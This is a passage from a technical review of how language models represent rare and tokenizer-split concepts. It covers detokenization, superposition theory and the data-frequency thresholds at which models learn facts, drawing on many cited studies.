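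Models use several layers to assemble a word from its tokens. In Llama-2-7b, Busigin and Pinter could recover 80% of the difference between a successful and a failed split by the third layer for words in two pieces and by the seventh for words in six. Going from two pieces to three added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one. This leaves fewer layers for anything that depends on the whole word, such as recalling a fact about it. The loss was modest in Kaplan and colleagues' capital-city test, where the model scored 95% with intact country names and 88% with split ones.

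The pieces of a split word can also appear in other words. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama-2-7b predicts almost the same next words as it does for the intact word, such as "technology". After the more natural-looking split into "advance" and "d", it predicts endings such as "raft" and "iet", apparently treating "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Across all the splits Busigin and Pinter examined, the 20% with the highest canonicity led to the same top prediction as the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest 20%.

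The assembled concept sits mainly at one position, so averaging a probe's readings over all of a word's tokens can understate how strongly the model represents it. If the reading for "reticulum" is 8 at "um" and 0 at the other three pieces, the average is 2. The model would then seem to represent "reticulum" only a quarter as strongly as a single-token word with a reading of 8, purely because the average includes the other three pieces.

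Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, measured how much information such shortcuts lose in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, including the recent Qwen3.6-27B. They split each of 500 single-token words in two (air + port) and tried to identify the original word's direction among all 500. Averaging the directions of the two pieces identified the right word in only 23 to 67% of cases, depending on the model. They also gave the models the split word in a prompt, followed by the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris". Activations recorded during that sentence identified the word in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases, so the models had assembled the word almost every time, and the information remained readable well after the word itself.

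Tools that translate activations into vocabulary entries have trouble with concepts that lack an entry. When a model represents a black hole without naming it, such a tool may show only "black". Gong and colleagues used these partial clues to propose full names and then scored the candidates. With the better of two underlying tools, the right name ranked in the top ten for 54.5% of prompts. When they added the right name to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten for 80.2 to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and tool. So in most of the failures, the model represented the concept but the right name was missing from the proposed candidates.

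Sparse autoencoders usually process one token's activation at a time, so they receive the concept at full strength at the token "um" and only fragments of it elsewhere. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, instead trained them on activations averaged over 32 to 512 tokens. In Qwen3.5-9B, 34.8% of the dictionary entries they sampled tracked a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for a standard token-level version. With cue words such as "wait" removed, the averaged version still detected 66% of passages where a reasoner abandons a plan, while the token-level versions detected under 5%.

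Averaging helps detect a change of plan because it combines evidence spread over many words. But for a rare term such as "reticulum", averaging over 32 tokens would shrink the reading from 8 to 0.25. Chunk-level training therefore looks promising for concepts such as deception and much less promising for rare terms, although Wang and colleagues did not test single words.

### Comparing strings on either side of the vocabulary cut-off

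Words that the tokenizer splits are usually rarer than words it keeps whole, so simply comparing the two groups would mix the effect of splitting with the effect of frequency. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) separates the two effects with a regression discontinuity design, a method from the social sciences for cases where an arbitrary cut-off decides who gets a treatment. For example, students just above and just below the pass mark for a scholarship are nearly alike, so a jump in their later results at the pass mark is probably due to the scholarship.

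For a tokenizer, the cut-off is the size of the vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding adds entries in a fixed order, and its builders stop at some round number such as 32,000. The entry just before the cut-off becomes a token, while the next candidate stays in two pieces even though it is about as common. Lesci and colleagues trained their own tokenizers past the cut-off to learn which candidates would have come next. Then they fitted

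Y = f(k) + ψW

to a window of 5,000 strings around the cut-off. Y is the average log-probability that the model gives to a string's characters where the string occurs, and k is the string's place in the order. The straight line f captures the gradual change with k, while W is 1 for strings in the vocabulary and 0 for the rest. The jump at the cut-off is ψ.

In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with an estimated −10.60 for the same strings without their own token. The difference, ψ, was 2.88 nats, so having its own token made a string about 17 times more probable. The gap was about 1 nat, a factor of 2.7, in a model with 850 million parameters, and similar in one with 340 million.

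A perfect model would have no gap, because it would give a string the same probability however a tokenizer split it. In an untrained model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token gets a probability of about 1 in 32,000, so splitting a string into two tokens instead of one lowers its log-probability by about 10.4 nats. Training removed most of this gap within 2,000 steps, but it then slowly widened again. Lesci and colleagues found no sign of it closing later, even in their largest models.

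This is the cleanest evidence that splitting matters apart from frequency, but the models were small and trained on English, and the estimate applies only to strings near the cut-off. It also measures how well a model predicts a string, not how well it represents the concept when the string appears in the input. The result seems to conflict with Kim's finding that a larger vocabulary made predictions of the rarest words worse. But both could be right, because Lesci and colleagues estimate the effect of adding one vocabulary entry while the others stay fixed, whereas Kim added 172,000 at once.

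### Unusual splits of familiar words

Models perform surprisingly well on words split in ways that did not appear in training. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks, with the words in the questions split at random or into single characters. The table shows the average share of their normal score that the models kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
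|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages make the weaker results look better than they are, because a model that guesses on a multiple-choice test still keeps part of its score. When text was split into single characters, OLMo's accuracy on the easier of two sets of school science questions fell from 85.4% to 36.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some unusual splits improved accuracy, however. Splitting long numbers into groups of three digits from the right, as people do with commas, raised Llama's accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%.

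Zheng and colleagues found that base models, which have not had chat training, responded to oddly split text with gibberish such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Yet the base version of Llama-3.1-8B correctly repeated 90.8% of oddly split words, close to the chat version's 92.0%. Neither version could reliably tell an odd split from a real misspelling. It seems that both recover the words but represent the text as full of typos, and the base model continues in the same style. Chat training mostly teaches the model to answer fluently even when the question looks badly written.

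In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) connect this robustness to detokenization. They fed models text split into single characters and checked whether they could read the original tokens from the activations. Blocking attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers made recovery much worse. Deleting the recovered tokens' directions from the early layers onward lowered accuracy on the questions, but deleting them only in late layers had little effect.

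However, the share of tokens a model recovers doesn't explain why some models lose more accuracy than others. On the easy science questions, Gemma-2-9B recovered up to 96.8% of the tokens and lost 3.5 points of accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B recovered only 53.8% and lost 2.3 points, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 69.9% and lost 35.8 points. Timing may be part of the reason, because Llama recovers only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest too late to be useful.

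All these experiments split words that had appeared many times in the training data in their ordinary form, so the layers had a well-trained representation to rebuild. A rare term that the tokenizer always splits has no such familiar form, and its pieces may have appeared together only a few dozen times. Busigin and Pinter point out that detokenization probably matters most for rare words, technical terms and names, which their method can't test. The experiments therefore show that splitting alone does limited damage to the representation of a familiar concept, but they don't show what happens when a concept is both split and rare.

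### Models without a fixed vocabulary

Some developers replace the subword vocabulary with the 256 possible bytes. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, were the first to match token-based models at scale this way, with up to 8 billion parameters. Their model groups bytes into patches and starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), the network learns where to put the boundaries as part of its own training. Both designs use separate components to combine bytes into larger units, so the main layers receive units that are already assembled.

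Edman and Fraser (2026) found in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* that models which compress bytes into word-level units are consistently worse at manipulating characters than models that use bytes throughout. But using bytes throughout makes the text several times longer, so training takes more computation. According to *Byte Language Models* (2026), byte models predict text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models trained with the same amount of computation. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) also describes byte models as struggling to match the training efficiency of subword models.

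Converting a finished subword model to bytes avoids much of that burden. *Bolmo* (2025) did this with models of 1 and 7 billion parameters and reports results that match or beat the best subword models of those sizes. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) converted a 27-billion-parameter model to plain bytes without any grouping. It replaced only the vocabulary and the embeddings, then trained the model further. The converted model kept most of its abilities and got better at character-level tasks, but it ran more slowly and lost some of its knowledge about characters. Its layers had learned their concepts from subwords, so the retained abilities are good evidence that a concept can survive a complete change of tokens.

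A byte vocabulary eliminates nearly all under-trained tokens, but it splits almost every word into several tokens, and rare words remain as rare as before. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compared two models with 350 million parameters, one using fixed groups of bytes and the other a vocabulary of 8,000 subwords. After equal fine-tuning, the byte model did better on character manipulation, while the subword model did better on a set of factual questions. The factual result would be consistent with the idea that assembling a name leaves fewer layers for recalling something about it, but a single comparison of small models can't establish the cause.

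## Why rare features share directions with others

Whatever tokenizer it uses, a language model has to represent the meaning of text in activations with a few thousand dimensions. Text can be about far more things than there are dimensions, so some features have to overlap. Which features overlap depends on how often each is active, how much it matters for prediction, and which other features tend to be active with it.

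### A small network with too few dimensions

Most theory on this subject starts from a small network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Its input is a list of n features, x₁ to xₙ. Each one is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to reconstruct it:

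h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

loss = average of I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + …

Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i, and the network uses the same direction to read the feature back. If the length of wᵢ is near 1, the network represents the feature, and if it is near 0, the network has dropped the feature. The importance Iᵢ stands for how much an error in that feature would hurt a real model's predictions.

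Without the ReLU, overlapping directions never pay. The loss of the linear version behaves roughly like

(sum over i of Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)²) + (sum over pairs i ≠ j of Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²)

Representing another feature shrinks the first sum, but any overlap between features increases the second. The best solution gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and leaves out the rest.

The ReLU removes much of the error that overlap causes. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the reading for feature j is wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ. When that number is negative, the ReLU correctly sets it to zero. Overlap therefore causes no error on such inputs if the two directions point away from each other, or if a negative bias cancels a small positive dot product. Errors remain when several features are active at once, which seldom happens when features are sparse.

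Elhage and colleagues trained such networks with five features and two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

### Two features competing for one dimension

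The smallest case shows what happens to a rare feature. Suppose that a common feature is active with probability p₁ and a rare one with probability p₂, independently, and that an active feature always has the value 1. With one dimension, h is a single number, and three choices of W are worth comparing:

- W = [1, 0] represents only the common feature. The best guess for the rare one is always its average, p₂, which costs I₂p₂(1 − p₂).
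- W = [0, 1] represents only the rare feature and costs I₁p₁(1 − p₁).
- W = [1, −1] represents both, with a positive h for the common feature and a negative h for the rare one. If both are active, they cancel and the network misses both, which costs (I₁ + I₂)p₁p₂.

In the table, the rare feature is active in 1% of inputs and the common one has an importance of 1.

| Common feature active | Importance of rare feature | Loss if rare one dropped | Loss if both share | Loss if common one dropped | Best choice |
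|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0120 | 0.24 | Drop the rare one |
| 10% | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0020 | 0.09 | Share |
| 10% | 200 | 1.98 | 0.201 | 0.09 | Rare one alone |

Sharing beats dropping the rare feature when

(I₁ + I₂)p₁ < I₂(1 − p₂)

For a very rare feature, 1 − p₂ is almost 1, so its own frequency hardly matters. With equal importance, the condition is that the common feature is active less than half the time. Rarity reduces the benefit of representing the feature and the loss from collisions by the same factor. For the rare feature to get the dimension to itself, errors on it must be weighted far more heavily than errors on the common feature. At the frequencies in the last row, its importance must exceed 89.

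With equal importance and p₂ at 1%, the best W jumps from [1, −1] to [1, 0] as p₁ passes 0.495. Elhage and colleagues found similar jumps in trained networks when they varied the sparsity of both features and the importance of one. The threshold here is in the frequency of the common feature, and the formula doesn't include the number of times the rare one appeared in training. Shi and colleagues mention a fourth outcome, which Tom McGrath calculated for a version without a bias. If both features are important and often active, they can end up with the same direction, and the network confuses them.

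*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) extends this comparison to features that are not independent. The loss from sharing a dimension then depends on how often both features are active together, so p₁ in the condition above becomes the fraction of the rare feature's appearances in which the common one is also active. "Byzantine Empire" could thus share a dimension with "knitting" with almost no loss, but sharing one with "history" in this way would erase both features nearly every time the empire came up.

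### Seldom active, or seldom trained on

These formulas describe the best possible network, which real training may not reach. A rare feature is seldom active, so sharing a direction with other features rarely causes interference. It is also seldom trained on, so its direction may still be far from the best one when training stops. Longer training brings the learned direction closer to the best one, which doesn't change.

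A rare concept's direction could overlap with others because the network lacks space or because it has trained too little. The two causes can look alike, but longer training fixes only the second. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes toy networks whose features seemed to overlap at high sparsity after 1,500 training steps, even though nothing forced them to share dimensions. Each sparse feature had appeared in only a few batches by then. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension.

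### Entanglement and the Welch bound

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, introduced a measure called entanglement, the largest absolute cosine between a feature's direction and any other feature's. It uses the absolute value because features with opposite directions are as hard to change separately as features with the same direction. In the one-dimensional example, the features that share the dimension have an entanglement of 1. The network reads both accurately most of the time, but pushing h towards one always pushes it away from the other.

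N directions in M dimensions can't all have low entanglement if N is larger than M. The matrix of all their dot products has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to N, and at most M of them differ from zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when the M eigenvalues are equal, which makes it at least N²/M. That sum equals the sum of all squared dot products. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal and dividing by the N(N − 1) remaining entries gives the smallest possible average of the squared overlaps. The largest overlap is at least the square root of that average:

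largest overlap ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

This is the Welch bound. For 12 features in 4 dimensions, it is √(8/44), or about 0.43. No arrangement reaches it, because that would require 12 lines with the same angle between every pair, and four dimensions allow at most six such lines. The bound applies to the set as a whole, so a single feature can still have an entanglement of zero if the others are packed more closely together.

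In a large model, the bound is very low. A million features in 4,096 dimensions could in principle have overlaps of about 0.016. If their directions were random, a typical feature's closest neighbour would have a cosine of about 0.08. Therefore, a shortage of dimensions alone can't explain why two features in such a model have a cosine of 0.5.

Li and colleagues used tiny transformers to test how entanglement depends on training data. They generated the training text from three Markov chains, processes in which the next token depends only on the current one. The chains shared four tokens, but each chain had its own rules for which token follows which. This gave 12 features, one for each pair of chain and token, for a residual stream with only four dimensions. The researchers varied the amount of data from one chain relative to the others and trained ten transformers on each mixture.

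The features of the two well-represented chains had an average entanglement of about 0.8. The scarce chain's features were more entangled at first, but their entanglement fell towards 0.8 as the chain's data increased. Li and colleagues then asked whether extra toxic text would also make the concept of toxicity less entangled in a billion-parameter model.

The experiment supports a link between data and entanglement but does not establish the cause. The scarce chain's count and rate rose together, so its features may have been entangled because they had less space in the transformer or because the transformer had not finished learning them. Even the common features were nearly twice as entangled as the Welch bound requires, so the scarce ones could improve only within the range between 0.8 and 1. Li and colleagues describe the drop as sharp in one place and gradual in another, and they did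 not test for a threshold.

Entanglement also depends only on a feature's closest neighbour. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure from Elhage and colleagues of how much of a dimension each feature has, which takes all its neighbours into account. For directions of equal length, it is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared cosines with every feature, including itself. A feature with one neighbour at a cosine of 0.5 has 0.8 of a dimension. A feature with a hundred neighbours at 0.1 has only half a dimension, although its entanglement is a fifth as large.

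### Words that help to represent each other

Overlap looks less harmful when the features come from real text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the network of Elhage and colleagues on the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the". Each input records only which words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, so the researchers call the setting bag-of-words superposition.

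To find out how well the network represents each word, they computed

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the word's value)

An R² of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average. The experiment compared the network's own decoder with a purely linear one, which has no ReLU. A word passed if its R² reached 0.5, meaning the decoder explained at least half of the variation in whether the word occurs. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed with the linear decoder. Another 4,073 passed only with the non-linear one, and the other 5,405 presumably failed with both.

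A linear decoder favours the more frequent of two features that share one dimension, because the best linear reading of h gives each feature an R² equal to its share of the total variance. Shi and colleagues calculate that two equally frequent features each get exactly 0.5. If the features are active in 10% and 1% of inputs, the common one gets 0.90 and the rare one 0.10. With the ReLU, the rare one's score rises to 0.90.

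An ordinary probe may still detect a word that fails the linear test. The ReLU decoder takes a linear reading and cuts it off at zero, and a probe also applies a cut-off to a linear reading. In the example, a probe that reports the rare feature whenever h is below −0.5 makes a mistake only when both features are active. The counts also depend on the 0.5 cut-off, and a stricter one would move some of the 522 words into the other group. The counts show that frequent words are easier to read linearly, but not that there is a jump at rank 522.

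Prieto and colleagues also found overlaps that improve reconstruction. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its reading was 0.2 instead of the correct 1. "December" and other related words raised the reading, and the overlap made the reconstruction more accurate in 81% of the passages containing "Christmas". A negative bias kept the reading at zero in most December passages that didn't mention Christmas. "Beatles" depended even more on context, with an R² near zero when it appeared alone and above 0.5 in real passages.

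Sharing directions in this way also reduces the total squared length of the weights. Representing 10,000 words with separate directions of length 1 requires a total of 10,000, while projecting them onto 800 shared directions requires only 800. With weight decay, the related words clustered more strongly.

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental overlap, as between marine biology and abstract algebra, from structural overlap that reflects a real relationship, as among the days of the week. Rare words seem to have a good deal of structural overlap. Even words with an R² below 0.3 formed clusters by subject, so the network had learned their general subject before it could represent them individually. A probe for a rare disease could therefore score well just by detecting medical text, unless the test includes passages about similar diseases. The network may also miss a rare concept in an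 unusual setting, where the concepts that usually appear with it are absent.

### Overlap matters when features are active together

Two directions can be close without ever interfering. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore propose a measure they call effective interference:

I = ρ × π × M

ρ is the cosine between the two directions, π is how often both features are active together, and M is the average product of their strengths when they are. A pair with a cosine of 0.8 that is active together once in a million inputs has an effective interference of 0.0000008 if M is 1. A pair with a cosine of only 0.1 that is active together in one input in a hundred reaches 0.001, over a thousand times more.

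Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on a small language model, Pythia-160M. During training, overlap across the whole dictionary rose, while effective interference peaked and then fell. The autoencoders separated directions that were often active together and let the others overlap. These results describe dictionary entries, which may not match the model's own features. A positive interference value I means only that two entries reinforce each other, which can make a reconstruction better or worse.

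The average is misleading in another way for rare concepts. A concept that is active in one in a million inputs has almost no effective interference with any other feature, because π can't exceed one in a million. But if a strong, overlapping feature is active every time the concept is, the model may misread the concept every time. Judging how well the model represents a rare concept requires defining π as the share of the concept's appearances in which the other feature is also active.

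Overlapping features interfere less when they are not active together, but steering removes this protection. Researchers add a concept's direction to the activations in texts where the concept is absent and other features are active. This shifts the readings of all overlapping features, even those that rarely occur with the concept in ordinary text. A model can therefore use a rare concept accurately even though nobody can steer it without affecting other features. The angles that entanglement measures are therefore what matter for steering.

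### What this predicts for a rare concept

In the two-feature example, the rare feature's own frequency almost cancelled out. A feature's frequency matters more in networks with many features. Guo and colleagues trained the toy network with 10,000 equally frequent features, about 50 of them active at a time. In narrow networks, some features had directions of ordinary length, while the rest had directions with almost no length. As width increased, the networks represented more features, until every feature had a direction. When the frequencies differed, the networks dropped the rarest features first and gave the most frequent ones more space.

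The difference comes from false alarms, which are positive readings for a feature that is absent. Two features represented as opposite directions in one dimension never cause false alarms for each other, but when dozens of features are active, their small overlaps sometimes add up to one. A rare feature is absent almost all the time, so as it gets rarer, the false alarms don't become less frequent, but the benefit of representing it shrinks. A more negative bias would suppress the false alarms, but it would also weaken the reading when the feature is present.

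The width needed to represent features grows slowly as they become more numerous and rarer. For n equally frequent features with E active on average, Guo and colleagues find that it grows roughly as E log(n/E). With E at 50, going from 10,000 features to 100,000 makes each one ten times rarer and raises the required width by about 43%. In their experiments with unequal frequencies, the frequencies vary less than in real text. In one, the most frequent of 10,000 features was about six times as frequent as the rarest, while under Zipf's law it would be 10,000 times as frequent.

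*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) derives how much of a dimension each feature should get in a related model with a simpler activation function. The answer depends on the features' kurtosis k, which is 3 for a normal distribution and much higher for features that are usually zero. For a feature of importance v, the share of a dimension is

C = ((k − 1)v/λ − 2) / (k − 3)

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 as 1. λ depends on the competition from all the other features. If k is 100, a feature gets nothing while v is below about 2% of λ. Its share then rises in a straight line, reaching half a dimension at 51% of λ and a full one at λ. If k is 3 or less, each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing.

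Theory predicts that a concept gets no direction of its own below some threshold of frequency and importance, and that above it, the concept's direction gradually overlaps less with those of other features. The threshold depends on the model's width and the competing features. Frequency here means the concept's share of the training text, not its total number of appearances during training, because these formulas contain no exposure count. Longer training on the same text can bring a model closer to its best arrangement of features, but it can't lift a concept over the threshold. A wider model or a larger share of text about the concept could do so.

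Large language models may already be wide enough to represent most features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that the loss of open language models falls roughly in inverse proportion to their width, as the toy model predicts when every feature has a direction. But the rarest concepts contribute so little to the average loss that a model could leave out many of them without changing this pattern.

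Training models of different widths on the same text would be a more direct test. If space is the limit, the threshold should move towards rarer concepts as width increases. But wider models also learn more from each exposure, so the comparison would be fair only once further training no longer changed the result.

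## How often a fact must appear before a model stores it

Several groups have run similar tests with facts, which are easier to study than concepts because a researcher can invent a fact, insert it into the training text a known number of times and then ask the model about it.

### Storing and forgetting

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained models with up to 500 million parameters on nothing but the biographies. Because the values were random, they could calculate how much information the text contained, which was about 47.6 bits per person without the name. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.)

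With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and with 100 exposures they stored about 1 bit. Cutting exposure tenfold only halved storage, so the relationship looks gradual. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter for similar models.

Adding other text made a much bigger difference. In one experiment, seven eighths of the tokens came from biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times but stored about 20 times less of this information. Longer training on the same mixture made up for most of the loss. After 1,000 exposures, the model stored only 1.3 times less than it had after 100 exposures without the extra text. When the extra text repeated the same 1,000 biographies, it did no harm.

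Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied the effect of a single exposure to a fact. They resumed training OLMo-7B from a saved checkpoint and inserted passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, every 100 steps. After each exposure, the log-probability of the right answer jumped and then fell. If the next exposure came before the gain had disappeared, the gains added up.

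The gain faded steadily on a logarithmic scale, so the model lost about as much of it between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Extrapolating this trend gives the interval after which none of the gain remains, which Chang and colleagues call the learnability threshold. If a fact returns only at longer intervals than that, its gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. The threshold therefore sets a minimum rate of exposure rather than a minimum number of exposures.

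The argument depends on the extrapolation, because if forgetting slowed down and left even a small trace of each exposure, the traces could slowly add up however far apart the exposures were. But some evidence suggests that forgetting can be nearly complete. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models on web text with deliberately inserted passages. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished one-billion-parameter model showed no memorization of them.

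### From chance to 80%

The strongest evidence for a true threshold comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Each biography has five sentences, one per attribute. The sentences' order and wording change with every appearance, so the model can't just memorize a fixed string. At test time, the model gets a prompt such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" and passes only if it continues with exactly the right city. Random guessing scores 0.44% on average across the five attributes.

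The mixing ratio is the share of training tokens that come from biographies. In one experiment, a model with 410 million parameters was trained on 32 billion tokens, with 1.28 million people in the biographies. It scored between 0.39% and 0.45%, no better than guessing, at mixing ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but scored 80% at a ratio of 0.4.

The change was less abrupt in a 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies. Its average accuracy over three training runs was 0.4% at a ratio of 0.2, 7.3% at 0.3, 27.5% at 0.35 and 58.1% at 0.45. Increasing model size at a fixed ratio also made accuracy jump from near zero to over 60%. The transitions also appeared in the validation loss, a graded measure, so pass-or-fail scoring can't have created them.

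Gu and colleagues tested whether the models at low ratios had seen each biography too few times. They trained the 70-million-parameter model at a ratio of 0.2 for 16 times as long, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero. At a ratio of 0.4, the same model had reached 40% accuracy after about 400 appearances.

The larger model shows the same pattern. A biography is about 100 tokens long, so we can calculate how often each one appeared. In two of the runs below, the researchers discarded some biographies so that the rest appeared more often.

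| Biographies | Mixing ratio | Training tokens | Appearances of each | Appearances per billion tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.2 | 128 billion | 200 | 1.6 | near zero |
| 1,280,000 | 0.3 | 32 billion | 75 | 2.3 | 0.45% |
| 800,000 | 0.2 | 32 billion | 80 | 2.5 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 0.2 | 32 billion | 89 | 2.8 | 39.8% |
| 1,280,000 | 0.4 | 32 billion | 100 | 3.1 | 80% |

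Accuracy depends on the rate of appearances rather than their total number. The run with the most appearances failed because they were spread over too much other text. Between the third and fourth rows, the rate rises by only 11%, but accuracy rises from 1.2% to 39.8%. The fourth score is probably an underestimate, since it seems to include the discarded biographies as failures. If so, accuracy was about 70% on the biographies the model was trained on.

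Below the threshold, a model may still learn the facts, but only with much more training. In the smaller model, the training needed to reach 40% accuracy grew at least exponentially with 1/r at low values of the ratio r. According to the fitted curves, lowering r from 0.3 to 0.25 made this training more than five times longer. If a fixed number of exposures were enough, it would have become only 1.2 times longer.

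Changing the batch size made little difference. Larger batches contain more appearances of a fact per training step but the same number per token, so the rate per token is what matters. Adam's bias against rare tokens is therefore unlikely to cause the jump, because that bias depends on appearances per batch.

Gu and colleagues found similar transitions when models learned two skills, calculating the slope of a line and picking the largest of 30 numbers. Both tasks have far too many possible inputs to memorize. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports a cut-off in model size for comparing entities. Among the OLMo 2 models, the 32-billion-parameter model learned the correct method after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The one- and seven-billion-parameter models never learned it.

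### Why a model with spare room ignores a fact

The models that failed had enough capacity to store the biographies. Each biography contains about 46 bits, so 1.28 million of them need about 59 million bits. Even at one bit per parameter, the larger model could hold seven times that. Gu and colleagues explain that the biographies compete with web text for the same capacity, and training uses that capacity for whatever lowers the average loss most.

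Suppose a model can store M bits and a given fact comes up in a fraction f of its predictions. If the loss is also measured in bits, storing one bit of the fact lowers the loss by one bit each time the fact comes up, so each bit stored lowers the average loss by f bits.

For web text, the benefit of another bit depends on how many the model has already spent. Its loss roughly follows a power law in the capacity m devoted to it:

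L(m) = C + A/mᵃ

C is the loss that no model can avoid, and A and a are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. The slope of this curve gives the benefit of one more bit:

aA / mᵃ⁺¹

The benefit shrinks as m grows, because the most useful patterns in web text come first. If the model devotes everything to web text, its last bit lowers the loss by aA/Mᵃ⁺¹. Moving that bit to the fact pays only if

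f > aA / Mᵃ⁺¹

(This assumes that facts make up a small share of the text. Otherwise, the right-hand side has an extra factor of 1 − r.)

Below this rate, every bit is more useful elsewhere, so the best possible model stores nothing about the fact. Above it, the best model stores as much of the fact as it can until the benefit of using another bit for web text rises to f. The formula does not include the number of exposures. Superposition theory also leads to a threshold rate, but there the limited resource is dimensions rather than storage.

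The formula also explains why the jump is so narrow. Suppose the facts need 5% of the model's capacity and a is 0.283, the value for the web text in this study. Storing all the facts leaves 95% of the capacity for web text, where the benefit of another bit is then 1/0.95¹·²⁸³, or about 1.07 times what it was when web text had all the capacity. A 7% rise in the facts' rate is therefore enough to move the model from storing none of them to storing all of them.

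All the biographies in a set appear at the same rate, so they cross the threshold together. If their rates followed Zipf's law, they would cross one after another, and the model's total knowledge would grow smoothly even though each fact had its own threshold.

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) builds on the same idea to predict how models of different sizes will perform on different data mixtures. Its predictions are reported to be more accurate than those of methods that treat size and mixture separately.

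### Larger models and rarer facts

According to the formula, the threshold rate should fall with model size M as 1/Mᵃ⁺¹. To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at very different rates, with all the biographies together making up 1% of the training text. For each model, they checked the groups from most to least frequent and noted where accuracy first fell below 80%.

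The theory predicted an exponent of 1.283, and the measured one was 1.152. This means that a model ten times larger has a threshold about 14 times lower (10¹·¹⁵²), rather than the predicted 19 times. The prediction is fairly close, considering that it came only from the loss on web text.

They then tested existing open models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about Wikidata facts. Nobody had counted how often each fact occurred in the training data, so they used the monthly views of the matching Wikipedia page as a stand-in. For each model, they looked for the popularity threshold above which it answered at least 60% of questions correctly. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold fell roughly as a power of model size, with a different exponent in each family.

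The PopQA result supports the link between model size and frequency, but it isn't evidence of a jump in accuracy. If accuracy rises smoothly with popularity and larger models do better throughout, larger models will still reach 60% accuracy on rarer facts than smaller models do.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a smooth curve of this kind. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked the answers automatically. In the 16 models they used for the main analysis, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, quality followed an S-shaped curve in

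1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S

where P is the number of parameters and S is the number of publications on the topic. Even on the steepest part of the curve, ten times as many publications raised the quality score by only about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet any cut-off on this smooth curve also gives a power law, in which the necessary S falls as 1/P³·².

The curve doesn't rule out thresholds for individual facts. Every topic includes both famous and obscure papers, so the average over a topic would rise smoothly even if each paper had its own threshold. The median citation count of correctly recalled papers was 2,419 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base version, which is consistent with such thresholds.

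### Signs of learning below the threshold

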